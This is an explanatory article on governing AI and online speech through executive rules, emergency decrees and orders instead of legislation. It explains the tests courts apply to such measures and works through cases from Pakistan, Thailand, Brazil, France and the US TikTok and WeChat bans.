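# Regulating AI by executive rule and emergency order instead of legislation

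## Executive rules, emergency orders and the tests courts apply to them

Regulation by executive rule means governing through measures that ministers, agencies and presidents issue themselves, rather than through laws that a legislature passes. Most modern states rely on it heavily. In the United Kingdom, rules that ministers and other bodies make under powers from Parliament account for most of the general public law, according to *Delegated Legislation*, the Hansard Society's guide to parliamentary procedure. Governments now use the same methods to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The attraction is speed, since a president or an agency can act while a bill would still be in committee. But courts can void such measures, and people who had no say in them may not accept them. Both risks depend a good deal on the kind of instrument.

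### The ladder of instruments

The instruments range roughly from those that are slow to make and hard to undo to those that are not legally binding.

Primary legislation, or statute, ranks above executive rules and orders. The legislature passes it, usually after committee work and votes in two chambers, and only the legislature can repeal it. Judges in the United States, India and many other countries, though not in Britain, can strike down a statute that breaches the constitution. Many statutes set only a framework and give a minister, an agency or a president the power to fill in the details. These statutes are called enabling acts.

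A delegated rule is binding law that the executive makes under an enabling act. British ministers mostly use a form called the statutory instrument, and Parliament's role varies. Under the most common procedure, which covers around two-thirds of the instruments that come before Parliament, the minister signs the rule into law and it stands unless Parliament rejects it within 40 days. Another 20 to 25 per cent need Parliament's approval in advance, which normally takes four to six weeks. With very few exceptions, members cannot amend the text, and they almost never reject it. The Hansard Society counted 16 rejections between 1950 and June 2022, with none in the House of Commons after 1979. Some enabling acts also let ministers amend an act of Parliament by delegated rule, which British lawyers call a Henry VIII power.

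American agencies make rules through a procedure called notice and comment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), the agency publishes a draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, takes comments from anyone interested, considers them, and publishes the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose. The agency normally has to go through the same steps to repeal the rule. Congress can override the rule by statute at any time.

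An emergency measure skips some of those steps because its makers claim that a threat cannot wait. British ministers can sign certain urgent rules into force at once, but the rules lapse unless Parliament approves them within a fixed period, usually 28 or 40 days. This works much like a sunset clause, which ends a measure on a set date unless someone renews it. The American equivalent has no such deadline. An agency may leave out notice and comment when it finds "good cause" to think the procedure "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how American law would treat restrictions on dangerous models, cites a 2012 audit that found about a third of federal rules had been issued without prior notice. The agency can withdraw an emergency measure, the legislature can override it, and a court can examine whether the emergency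 justified skipping the usual steps.

A president can act with even less procedure. An executive order is a written directive from the president. By custom, the White House budget office reviews it first, then the Justice Department checks its legality and the Federal Register's office checks for clerical errors before the president signs it. Richards (2021) points out in *Executive Orders* that a president faces no consequences for skipping these steps, and that important orders have been issued without them. An order must, however, rest on either the president's own constitutional powers or power delegated by Congress. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute behind notice and comment, does not apply to the president personally, so challengers usually sue the officials who carry out the order. The weakness of executive orders is that any later president can revoke them by signing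 a new one, and Congress can cancel the effect of those that rest on power it delegated. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, about fifteen months after President Biden signed it.

A company-specific order might require one developer to withdraw a model, sell a subsidiary or stop an export. A minister, an agency or a president issues it under an enabling act, which alone determines the procedure. Some acts require notice and a hearing, while others require little more than a letter. Notice and comment does not help the firm, because that procedure governs general rules. The issuer can lift the order as easily as it imposed it. If it does not, the firm has to go to court, or to an appeal body where the act provides one.

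Advisory statements, or guidance, have the least legal force. An agency writes down what it expects, usually without following a fixed procedure, and can withdraw the text at any time. Ignoring guidance is not illegal, yet firms often obey it. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, examined why in 2017, using interviews with 135 people in agencies, industry and non-governmental organisations. A firm may need the agency's approval for its next product, or may face repeated inspection under rules that no one can follow perfectly. It may also be unable to afford an enforcement case, even one it would win. Officials also have reason to apply guidance rigidly, because a concession to one firm brings complaints of favouritism from its rivals. Guidance can also be hard to challenge, because American courts review only "final" agency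 action, meaning action with legal consequences, and guidance may have none.

These categories overlap in practice. An executive order can be an emergency measure and can name a single company. The cases depend on which steps the executive skipped and which statute, if any, allowed it to skip them.

### The argument from pace

The usual argument for regulating by executive rule or emergency order instead of legislation is that statutes cannot keep up with technology, which writers on technology policy call the pacing problem. Larry Downes stated it early on in his book *The Laws of Disruption*, quoted in the Technology Liberation Front's *three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018): "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, made the argument in 2011 about robotics, biotechnology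 and other fields, and Tekla Emborg applied it to AI in Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023).

Emborg's main example is the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in 2021 with no definition of general-purpose AI, because the drafters had in mind systems that each did one job. ChatGPT then reached 100 million users in two months, where Facebook had needed four and a half years, and negotiators spent the last weeks of 2023 arguing over how the Act should cover such models. It came into force in August 2024. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes a further change, the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in OpenAI's o series in 2024 and DeepSeek's R series in 2025. One of them, o3, solved over 25 per cent of the problems in a hard mathematics benchmark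 on which earlier models had managed 2 per cent. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected those problems to remain beyond AI for several years. A legislature that fixes a list of dangerous capabilities in a statute is making the same kind of forecast, and a statute is much harder to correct.

The case for executive rules also rests on expertise. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, notes that legislatures often create agencies because they cannot follow developments in a technical field. The Hansard Society similarly says that Parliament lacks the time and capacity to legislate as quickly and in as much detail as government now needs. Kolt et al. argue that in systems where harm cascades, the case for strong intervention can be best when information is worst, as with border closures early in a pandemic, because by the time regulators understand the danger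 they may be unable to contain it. This favours an authority that can act early and revise its rules often.

One good objection to the pacing argument is that ordinary delegated rules are also slow. Mark and Scher describe the US process, in which the White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a significant draft, public comment takes 30 to 60 days, and the office can take another 90 days to review the final text. That adds up to as much as eight months, not counting research and drafting, and a model can be out of date by then. They want Congress to give an AI regulator new powers and exempt it from parts of this procedure. So the pacing argument, if it holds at all, counts against careful rulemaking as well as statutes, which its proponents may not want. It pushes governments towards emergency measures and orders, where the legal risk is highest.

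A different objection is that legislatures are often slow because their members disagree. American politics in the autumn of 2026 fits this reading fairly well. The Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes an industry urgently warning about harm from its own products while neither Congress nor the president hurried to act. CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* that some House Democrats wanted the Speaker to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards. After the November elections, Londono (2026) wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress had an appetite for heavy regulation, but that any bill would have to survive the veto of a president who wanted a light touch. Nobody in these accounts was waiting to understand the technology better. When disagreement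 causes the delay, an executive rule settles a live dispute in favour of whoever holds the office more than it closes a gap between law and technology.

The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* lists the ability to act without waiting for Congress or agency rulemaking among the attractions of an executive order, but a successor with other views has the same ability. Marchant himself draws a different lesson from the pacing problem in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, where he prefers non-binding instruments and defends them as possibly "the worst form of governance, except for all the others".

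### Five grounds for voiding a measure

In judicial review, a court examines whether an executive act is lawful. Someone has to bring the case, and in American federal courts the challenger must show a concrete injury of their own. The grounds on which judges void executive measures fall into five groups, though the details differ between countries.

The most basic challenge to an executive measure is that it is ultra vires ("beyond the powers"), meaning that the enabling act gave the executive no power to take it. A telecommunications agency with power over "radio equipment", for example, could be challenged on this ground if it ordered every chatbot developer to obtain a licence. The dispute is then about what the statute means. From 1984, American judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*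 (2024) they have decided the meaning for themselves. Under the major questions doctrine, the Court also requires clear authorisation from Congress when the executive claims a power of vast economic or political significance.

Sometimes the enabling act grants the power, and the objection is that the legislature had no right to give it away. American law requires the statute to contain an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever uses the power, a test that dates from a 1928 tariff case. Challengers very rarely win on it. The European Union's treaties set a firmer limit, allowing the Commission to supplement or amend only the "non-essential elements" of a law. An act whose single clause allowed a minister to "make any rule about AI that the minister thinks wise" would plainly breach such limits.

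More often, the executive has the power to act but follows faulty procedure, either by skipping a required step or by using an emergency exception without an emergency. American judges read the good-cause exception narrowly, but they do sometimes accept it. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), a federal appeals court let aviation authorities skip public comment on a rule for revoking the licences of pilots who posed a security risk, even though the government had adopted the rule in 2003, well over a year after the September 11 attacks that prompted it. Judges also compare the final rule with the draft, because a comment period does little good if the two differ greatly. For example, an agency might take comments on labels for AI-generated images and then, in its final rule, ban image generators from schools.

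Judges may also find that the reasons for a measure are missing or arbitrary. The leading American case, *State Farm* (1983), which concerned vehicle safety, requires an agency to examine the relevant data and connect the facts it found to the choice it made. An agency would fail this test if it banned all models above a certain size to stop fraud when its own study had traced most fraud to small ones. Judges look only at the reasons the agency gave at the time, so government lawyers cannot supply better ones later. They do not ask whether the policy was wise, and they tend to defer more to agencies on scientific predictions. Caputo sees this review of reasons as a workable substitute for expertise, since a judge who could never set a safety threshold can still check whether the agency explained the one it set. Thresholds are still a weak spot for AI rules, because a well-supported figure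 may look arbitrary a year later.

Finally, a measure may breach people's rights even if the executive had the power, followed every step and gave its reasons. Freedom of expression is the right that matters most for online speech and AI. Mark and Scher expect American courts to protect much of what people write with language models, and perhaps some of the code. If so, a rule that targets particular content must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, while a content-neutral rule faces an easier test. Courts in Europe, India and elsewhere similarly ask whether a measure is proportionate, which means that it serves a legitimate aim, that no milder measure would have worked, and that the damage to the right is not out of scale with the benefit. Vagueness is a separate fault, because people cannot obey a rule if they have to guess what it means, and they tend to protect themselves by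 saying less. An order that shut down a chatbot nationwide because a few of its answers were "contrary to public harmony", a phrase that no law defined, would be both vague and disproportionate.

### Interim relief, annulment and mootness

A case can take years to reach final judgment, and the measure normally stays in force meanwhile. A challenger can therefore ask for interim relief, a court order that suspends the measure until the case is over. In the United States this is called a stay or a preliminary injunction. Judges generally require the challenger to show that it will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that a later victory could not repair. They also weigh the public interest. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court stayed an air-pollution rule because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to adequately answer one of the public comments on it. For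 a product that sells for only a few months before it is replaced, the ruling on interim relief may matter more than the final judgment.

If the court finds the measure unlawful at the end of the case, it annuls the measure. What the government can do next depends on the ground for annulment. An agency that skipped a step or gave poor reasons can correct the fault and issue much the same rule again. If the enabling act did not give the agency power to make the rule, a new statute is needed. A breach of constitutional rights is harder to repair, because a statute with the same content may be struck down for the same reason.

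Many cases end before the courts settle whether a measure was lawful. American federal courts must dismiss a case as moot when the dispute is no longer live, most simply because the measure has ended. Stopping the challenged conduct after being sued does not always make a case moot, since the party might resume it. But the Congressional Research Service notes that some appeals courts are readier to accept the government's word on this than a private party's, and have dismissed cases even though the agency could in theory bring the rule back. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, a district court blocked the federal mask mandate on public transport, partly because the health agency had misused the good-cause exception, but the case became moot once the government declared the emergency over. Challenges to short-lived measures are especially likely to end this way, which leaves the next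 government with little guidance on what it may do.

### Legality and legitimacy

All these tests concern legality, meaning whether the maker of the measure had the power to make it and used that power within the law. Legitimacy is the separate question of whether the people under a rule have reason to accept it as rightly made. An unelected official can lawfully issue an order on a question that voters never discussed, and an order can be illegal even if it is popular.

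Procedure gives executive rules some legitimacy. Caputo argues that public comment improves rules by bringing in local knowledge and also gives those affected a part in making them. That may be enough for technical questions, but it does less to legitimize choices about values, such as how much privacy to give up for security. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that review of procedure is least adequate for these choices because it cannot supply the democratic authority of a vote in Congress.

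The EU lets the Commission act, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, can object or take the power back. Emborg argues in the Verfassungsblog essay that this preserves democratic control, and that timelier rules may win acceptance through their results. That may be right, but the right to object preserves control only if someone uses it. The British record of 16 rejections in seven decades is not encouraging, even allowing for the drafts that ministers must have dropped because they expected to lose.

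American executive orders lack even that built-in check. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objected that President Trump's new 2026 order on AI rested on broad executive discretion and was meant to bypass both ordinary rulemaking and accountability in the courts. That objection would hold even if every act under the order were lawful.

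## Four emergency measures on online speech that courts rejected

Between July 2021 and May 2024, the governments of Thailand, Brazil, Pakistan and France each used an emergency power to control what people could see or post online, and courts ruled against all four. The presidents of Pakistan and Brazil issued decrees with the force of statute, which their constitutions allow only in urgent cases. Thailand's prime minister relied on an enabling act, and France's relied on a doctrine that judges had developed without a statute. Judges suspended the Thai and Brazilian measures after about a week and struck down the Pakistani one after about seven weeks, but a court did not annul the French block until ten months after it ended.

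### Pakistan's cybercrime ordinance

Pakistan's constitution lets the president legislate by ordinance when parliament is not sitting and circumstances require immediate action. An ordinance has the same force as an act of parliament, but it expires after a few months unless parliament keeps it in force. In February 2022, President Arif Alvi used this power to amend the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act (PECA), the country's main cybercrime law.

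According to The News' *PECA ordinance declared unconstitutional by IHC*, the government said it wanted to curb "fake news", while journalists and other critics saw an attempt to silence dissent on social media. The stated aim was a serious one, because a false accusation can spread across a country in hours and a civil judgment years later does little for the victim. But false stories were not new in February 2022, and this aim does not explain why the government could not wait for parliament to sit before amending the law.

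The ordinance mainly changed section 20 of the act, which covers defamation. According to the legal database CYRILLA, it raised the penalty and made the offence cognizable (police could arrest a suspect without a warrant), non-bailable (the suspect had no right to bail) and non-compoundable (the two sides could not settle the case). Anyone could file a complaint on behalf of the person defamed, so a politician's supporters could start a prosecution over a remark about him. The ordinance also removed an exemption for television programmes.

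The journalists' union, the broadcasters' association and a former senator were among those who petitioned the Islamabad High Court. Chief Justice Athar Minallah struck the ordinance down on 8 April 2022 in a four-page order. Business Recorder's *IHC declares PECA Ordinance 2022 unconstitutional* quotes his two grounds: the ordinance breached fundamental rights, including free speech and the right to information, and the "jurisdictional preconditions" for issuing it did not exist. Parliament could have avoided the second problem by passing the same text as an ordinary act, but the finding on rights would still have applied.

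According to Digital Rights Monitor's *Islamabad High Court Quashes PECA Amendment Ordinance* (2022), Minallah also held part of the wording of section 20 in the original act unconstitutional, which left the government with a weaker defamation law than it had before the ordinance. He ordered the government to investigate how officials had abused the law and report within 30 days.

### Thailand's ban on messages that may cause fear

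Section 9 of Thailand's 2005 Emergency Decree allows the prime minister to issue regulations during a state of emergency. Prime Minister Prayut Chan-o-cha used this power repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic. His Regulation No. 29, dated 29 July 2021 and in force from the next day, banned people from distributing messages that "may instigate fear". It repeated wording from Regulation No. 27, issued on 10 July, as the International Commission of Jurists' *Thailand* (2021) points out. No. 29 also provided for cutting off internet service to the IP address (the number that identifies a connection) used to send a forbidden message.

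The government presented the regulation as a response to "fake news" about the pandemic. False claims about cures or vaccines can lead to deaths during an epidemic, so a regulator has good reason to act on them quickly. But the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins notes in *Thai court rules that regulation restraining internet access violates right* that the ban's wording was not limited to false or distorted information. An accurate report about full hospitals could frighten people as much as an invented one. The government was also facing growing criticism of its handling of the epidemic, which made it easy to suspect that the ban had another purpose.

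The media company Reporter Production and others petitioned the Civil Court on 2 August. The court held a hearing and issued an injunction on 6 August, a week after the regulation took effect.

The court's main ground was that section 9 gave the prime minister no authority to suspend internet service, as Thai PBS World's *Thai Civil Court issues injunction against PM’s decree banning fake news* reported. The rule was plainly ultra vires, so the court did not need to decide how dangerous the misinformation was. But the judges also had objections that a better-drafted enabling act would not have fixed. They found the phrase about instigating fear ambiguous. They also pointed out that a cut-off applies to everything a person might send afterwards, so it would end up "hindering communication and dissemination of information not having malicious intent", as quoted in Access Now's *Thailand empowers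 state authorities to violate rights by censoring online content* (2021). A person who forwarded one alarming rumour could lose the connection they used for work or to call a doctor.

The court added that Thailand already had laws the government could use against misinformation, according to the Bangkok Post's *PM revokes order gagging free speech after court injunction* (2021). This considerably weakens a claim of emergency, because a new power is needed only if the existing ones are inadequate. Prayut revoked the regulation within days, and the press reported this on 10 August. The injunction did not cover Regulation No. 27, which contained a similar ban on frightening messages.

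### Brazil's provisional measure on content removal

Article 62 of Brazil's constitution lets the president adopt a provisional measure "in case of relevance and urgency". It has the force of law as soon as the president publishes it. The president must send it to Congress at once, and it lapses if Congress does not convert it into a statute in time. Jorge Filho (2026), in *A devolução de medidas provisórias no processo decisório brasileiro*, contrasts this with the decree-laws of earlier Brazilian constitutions, which became permanent if parliament did nothing. Provisional measures cannot address some subjects, including political rights and electoral law.

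President Jair Bolsonaro issued Provisional Measure 1,068 on 6 September 2021, amending a 2014 statute called the Marco Civil da Internet. Article 19 of that statute gave platforms a safe harbour, under which they were generally liable for a user's post only if they ignored a court order to remove it. The statute also left platforms broadly free to remove posts under their own terms of service, and Bolsonaro wanted to restrict that freedom.

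His measure applied to social networks with at least ten million registered users in Brazil. These networks could delete posts or suspend accounts only for "just cause", which the measure defined in a long list. The list included nudity, incitement to serious crimes, impersonation and breaches of intellectual property, but not false information in general. A network also had to tell users which rule they had broken, let them contest the decision, and restore anything it had wrongly removed. Fines could reach 10 per cent of the corporate group's revenue in Brazil. The networks had 30 days to rewrite their policies.

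The case for these rules was stronger than Bolsonaro's critics tended to admit. Ministers wrote in their explanatory memorandum that platforms were removing the accounts and posts of a growing number of Brazilians without giving reasons, and that most of them had no quick way to appeal. About 150 million people, over 70 per cent of the population, used social networks, and pandemic restrictions had made those networks more important for public debate. The government's lawyers added in the Advocacia-Geral da União's *Informações n. 00158/2021/CONSUNIAO/CGU/AGU* (2021) that Germany's federal court had voided some of Facebook's moderation terms that July for lack of due process.

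Solidariedade, one of six political parties that challenged the measure, disputed its urgency, arguing that nothing extraordinary had happened after years under the 2014 law to justify such a sudden change. The timing also invited suspicion, because Bolsonaro signed the measure on the eve of the 7 September rallies, and Twitter and Facebook had deleted some of his posts, as Crusoé's *PGR defende suspensão de 'MP das redes' de Bolsonaro* noted.

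The legal dispute was over who decides what counts as urgent. In the Advocacia-Geral da União's *Ações Diretas de Inconstitucionalidade nº 6991, 6992, 6993, 6994, 6995 e 6996* (2021), the government's lawyers argued that this was a political judgement for the president, subject to review by Congress. They had good precedents. In a 2015 case about compound interest, the Supreme Court had held that judges should void a provisional measure on this ground only when relevance and urgency were completely absent. In a 2020 case about taxes on banks, it limited review to when the lack of urgency was certain, and told judges to defer unless they had solid evidence of abuse. Even Augusto Aras, the prosecutor-general, who wanted the measure suspended, advised the court to let Congress consider urgency first.

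The objection to waiting is that the measure binds people in the meantime. Jorge Filho notes that a plainly unconstitutional measure could have effects for weeks or months if nobody could stop it before the legislative procedure ended. Platforms would have had to change their rules within 30 days, and a later vote in Congress could not have undone the effect of those rules on what people had already posted and argued.

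Justice Rosa Weber suspended the measure on 14 September, eight days after Bolsonaro issued it. *Brazil's Supreme Court justice suspends provisional measure hindering removal of content*, in The Rio Times, reported that she accepted that judges should interfere only in "absolutely exceptional" cases but thought this was one of them. Weber found no legal urgency and an apparent abuse of the president's rule-making power, according to the Portuguese technology site TEK. The full court still had to confirm her provisional order.

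On the same day, Rodrigo Pacheco, the president of the Senate and of Congress, returned the measure to Bolsonaro, which ended its passage through Congress. In the act of return (Congresso Nacional, 2021), he argued that the measure dealt with political rights and free expression and would affect elections, subjects he considered off limits to provisional measures. He also objected that the Senate had already passed a bill on the same matter, that a working group in the lower house was studying it, and that members had approved public hearings on it. In his view, the president was trying to get ahead of that process, and the sudden change and short deadline left the platforms unsure of their legal position.

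Weber then closed the cases as moot, and the court cancelled the session at which all the justices would have voted. The court therefore never made a final ruling on whether the measure was urgent or whether its moderation rules were constitutional. The legal basis for returning a measure is also uncertain. Jorge Filho points out that the constitution does not mention the practice, which dates from 1989, and that the Supreme Court gave the return effect here without declaring it valid. Congresso em Foco counted only three returns between 1988 and Bolsonaro's presidency. Pacheco defended Congress's right to deliberate, but he made the decision alone, before either chamber had voted.

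Brazilian law has since moved in the opposite direction from the one Bolsonaro wanted. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that article 19 was partly unconstitutional because it did not protect people enough (Supremo Tribunal Federal, *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*, 2025). The court settled the ruling's final wording on 17 June 2026, the local news site Itabira Online reported. Platforms can now be liable for illegal posts they fail to prevent or remove, which gives them a reason to take down more.

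### France's block of TikTok in New Caledonia

New Caledonia is a French territory in the Pacific. Riots broke out there on 13 May 2024, while the French parliament was considering a constitutional amendment to change who could vote in the territory's elections. Armed groups attacked public buildings, shops and homes, and set up roadblocks. Prisoners mutinied in the capital, Nouméa. By 23 May six people had died and more than 170 were injured.

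On 14 May the French prime minister decided to block TikTok throughout the territory, and the local telecommunications office began blocking it the next day. He relied on the theory of exceptional circumstances and named no law authorizing the block. A French law of 1955 on states of emergency lets the interior minister block online services, but only those that incite or glorify terrorism. The American president, by contrast, had cited emergency statutes when he moved against the same app in 2020.

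French administrative judges developed this theory during the First World War. It now applies when events seriously obstruct the work of public authorities, threaten public health or access to essential services, or disturb public order in a particularly grave way. If an authority cannot deal with such events under the ordinary rules, it may take urgent measures outside its normal powers. The measures must be indispensable at the time, and the administrative courts can review them in full.

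Two civil liberties groups, La Quadrature du Net and the Ligue des droits de l'homme, and several individuals asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to suspend the block. They used a fast procedure for protecting fundamental freedoms, in which a judge is supposed to rule within 48 hours. An applicant must show both a serious and obviously illegal breach of a fundamental freedom and a need for protection at very short notice. The judge dismissed the case on 23 May for lack of urgency, without deciding whether the block was legal.

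The applicants had argued that an attack on free expression was serious enough to count as urgent in itself. The Conseil d'État's *TikTok in New Caledonia* explains that the judge disagreed and required evidence of immediate and concrete consequences for their own situation and interests. Someone who depended on TikTok for their income might have had a better case. The judge also weighed the public interest in restoring order against the applicants' claim. The block affected a single network and left the press, television, radio and every other platform available. The government claimed that the block had helped to calm the unrest and promised to lift it as soon as the disturbances stopped.

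The prime minister lifted the block on 29 May. La Quadrature du Net's *TikTok censorship in New Caledonia* complains that this was more than 24 hours after the state of emergency ended. It also calls the judge's decision unfair for relying on the government's assurance that the block would end soon.

The Conseil d'État (2025) ruled on legality on 1 April 2025, 322 days after the prime minister's decision, and accepted much of the government's case. It found that the riots amounted to exceptional circumstances and that people had used TikTok to spread calls to violence, which travelled very quickly because of the platform's recommendation algorithms. The applicants argued that the 1955 law, by allowing blocking only for terrorism, ruled out any other block, but the judges held that the older doctrine could fill the gap when no statutory power was adequate. They also rejected the argument that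 human rights treaties require a written law for such restrictions, because the case law was settled enough for people to foresee how it would apply.

But the judges set three conditions for a complete block that no statute authorises. The block must be indispensable for dealing with the exceptional events. There must be no less restrictive technical measure immediately available. And the block must be provisional, lasting only as long as the authorities need to find and introduce such a measure, for example by working with the platform to disable certain functions. The prime minister's decision failed the third condition because it imposed a total block for as long as the unrest continued, whether or not a milder measure became possible. The court annulled it as a disproportionate restriction of free expression and access to information.

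The two rulings are legally consistent because they answered different questions, but the contrast is uncomfortable. In May 2024 the government's promise to lift the block when the riots ended helped its case, as evidence that the measure was temporary. In April 2025 that same link to the riots was the main reason the block was illegal, because nobody knew when the riots would end. A judge who had considered legality at the start might have left the block in place for a few days while ordering the government to look for alternatives.

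The annulment came too late to help TikTok users in New Caledonia, but unlike the Brazilian cases, it produced a final ruling.

The French ruling partly favours the executive. Verfassungsblog's *The (TikTok) Ban Is Dead, Long Live the Ban* (2025) warns that the ruling could greatly broaden emergency powers and weaken the rule of law. This worry seems justified, because the judges confirmed that a prime minister may block a social network for reasons parliament never wrote into the emergency law. A future government facing similarly serious riots could probably meet the conditions by setting a short time limit and immediately asking the platform about milder measures. Under the fast procedure, such a block might again end before any court considered whether it was legal.

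## TikTok and WeChat: emergency orders blocked, a statute upheld

In August 2020 President Trump used emergency powers to order bans on two Chinese-owned apps, the video platform TikTok and the messaging service WeChat, but federal judges blocked both bans before they took effect. In April 2024 Congress passed a law with similar restrictions on TikTok, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025. Because both attempts targeted TikTok, they offer something close to a controlled comparison of emergency orders and legislation, although the measures also differed in other ways.

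### Emergency powers and their exceptions

The 2020 bans rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which Trump later used for the tariffs at issue in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. Under the act, the president first declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then regulate or prohibit almost any transaction involving property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, and he can delegate that power to the head of an agency.

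American judges tend to treat the existence of an emergency as a political question, but they review whether the president's measures stay within the power Congress gave him. The emergency Trump relied on concerned foreign technology in general, and he had declared it in May 2019, fifteen months before he acted against the apps. In Brazil, a gap like that would have invited a challenge to the measure's urgency. The WeChat users who sued told the court they did not dispute the declaration.

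They had better arguments under two IEEPA exceptions that protect communication. The president may not regulate, "directly or indirectly", personal communications that involve no transfer of anything of value. He also may not regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials", such as publications, films and photographs. Congress added this second exception in 1988, after officials had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries, as the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania recounted in *Marland v. Trump* (2020). The government had routinely defended such restrictions as incidental to trade policy, so Congress barred indirect regulation too. In 1994 it extended the exception to any "format or medium of transmission", and the exception has since come up in arguments about AI models.

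### The orders of August 2020

Trump signed separate orders against TikTok and WeChat on 6 August 2020. He gave similar reasons in both, arguing that the Chinese government could obtain the large amounts of personal data the apps collected and could use the apps to spread propaganda and censor its critics. He left the Commerce Department to decide which transactions to ban, and it published its lists on 18 September.

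The bans barred companies from offering the apps in app stores, hosting their data or carrying their traffic under contract, but Americans could still lawfully open either app. The WeChat bans were all to start on 20 September. For TikTok, the app-store ban was to start on 27 September and the rest on 12 November.

The first ruling came on 19 September from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020). Judge Laurel Beeler found "serious questions" about whether the WeChat ban breached the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. This standard is easier to meet than showing a probable win, but federal courts in the western states accept it when denying an injunction would harm the challengers far more than granting one would harm the government.

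About 19 million people in the United States regularly used WeChat. Many of them knew little English, and China blocked the Western apps they might have used to reach relatives there. One plaintiff ran a mental health charity that served more than 400 people through WeChat, most of whom were elderly or knew little English. Beeler accepted that there was considerable general evidence of a threat from China. But she found "scant little evidence" that banning WeChat for everyone would address it, and pointed to milder options such as keeping the app off government devices, as Australia had done. She was not persuaded, on the record before her, that the ban also broke IEEPA's rule on personal communication.

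Beeler suspended the WeChat list nationwide. When the government asked her to lift the injunction during its appeal, it gave her more evidence about national security, according to Goldman's *Another Court Rejects Trump’s Censorial Anti-TikTok EO*. The government would have done better to gather that evidence before announcing the ban.

TikTok won its first injunction on 27 September, hours before app stores would have had to drop it, but the injunction covered only the app-store ban. On 30 October Judge Wendy Beetlestone, ruling in *Marland*, blocked the whole TikTok list at the request of three people who earned money from their videos, one of whom charged brands $5,000 to $10,000 per video.

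Beetlestone granted the injunction on the ground that the list exceeded the government's legal authority. The government argued that it was regulating only dealings between businesses and that any effect on users' videos was incidental. She replied that Congress had rejected this argument in 1988, and that the list would stop more than 100 million Americans from exchanging videos. The government also complained that her reading would create an "IEEPA-free zone". She answered that Congress had created that zone itself. In weighing the public interest, she noted that the government's own descriptions of the threat were "phrased in the hypothetical". The injunction was nationwide because nobody could explain how to keep TikTok running for only the three plaintiffs and their millions of followers. Jeydel and Egan (2021), in *An “IEEPA-Free Zone” for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?*,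 called the injunction extraordinary.

The last ruling came on 7 December from the US District Court for the District of Columbia, in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020). Judge Carl Nichols, who had issued the September injunction, extended it to the whole list. He agreed that the list probably broke IEEPA's limits, but he focused more on the government's aim than on the list's effect. He suggested that officials might not be regulating news if they closed the *New York Times* for smuggling drugs along with its newspapers, but would be if they cut off its paper and ink to stop Russian propaganda. The Commerce Department's memorandum listed propaganda among its targets, and the data the department wanted to keep from China included "text, images, video, and audio", which is everything people post on TikTok. So the list indirectly regulated both personal communications and informational materials.

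Nichols also thought the Commerce Department had probably acted arbitrarily, a ground unrelated to IEEPA. On 14 August Trump had separately ordered TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business by 12 November. The department's own memorandum treated a complete sale as the only thing that would remove the risk, yet the department never considered making the ban depend on whether the sale failed. Government lawyers conceded that the ban would have started on 12 November even if ByteDance had sold.

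No appeal court settled whether purpose or effect is the right test. The question still matters because a president who shut down an app for reasons unrelated to its content might pass Nichols's test but fail Beetlestone's. President Biden revoked both orders on 9 June 2021 through *Executive Order 14034*, which made the appeals moot. He kept the underlying emergency in force and told the Commerce Department to assess foreign apps through "rigorous, evidence-based analysis".

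### The statute and *TikTok v. Garland*

The rulings on IEEPA left Congress free to write a different statute. A commentary in Lawfare on Nichols's September decision pointed out that he had not second-guessed the government's security concerns and had held only that IEEPA could not be used against this kind of company.

Congress legislated only after another attempt at a settlement. Throughout 2021 and 2022, ByteDance negotiated with officials over an agreement that would let it keep TikTok under security conditions. The officials decided that its proposal did not reduce the risk enough, and the talks stalled. The House passed a bill by 352 votes to 65 on 13 March 2024. The Senate approved it by 79 to 18 on 23 April as part of a package that included foreign aid, and it became law the next day.

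The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act makes it unlawful to distribute, maintain or update a covered app through an app store or hosting service in the United States. Congress named ByteDance and TikTok in the Act. The president can add other apps with more than a million monthly users if a foreign adversary controls them and they pose a significant threat, but he must first give public notice and report to Congress. The prohibitions start 270 days after an app is designated, which for TikTok meant 19 January 2025. They do not apply if the owner completes a "qualified divestiture", a sale that the president determines will end the adversary's control and rule out continued cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. The president may extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certifies to Congress that a sale is making progress.

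TikTok and a group of its users argued that the Act breached the First Amendment. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Act, even assuming it had to pass the strictest test. The US Supreme Court also upheld it in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on 17 January 2025, a week after hearing argument and two days before the deadline.

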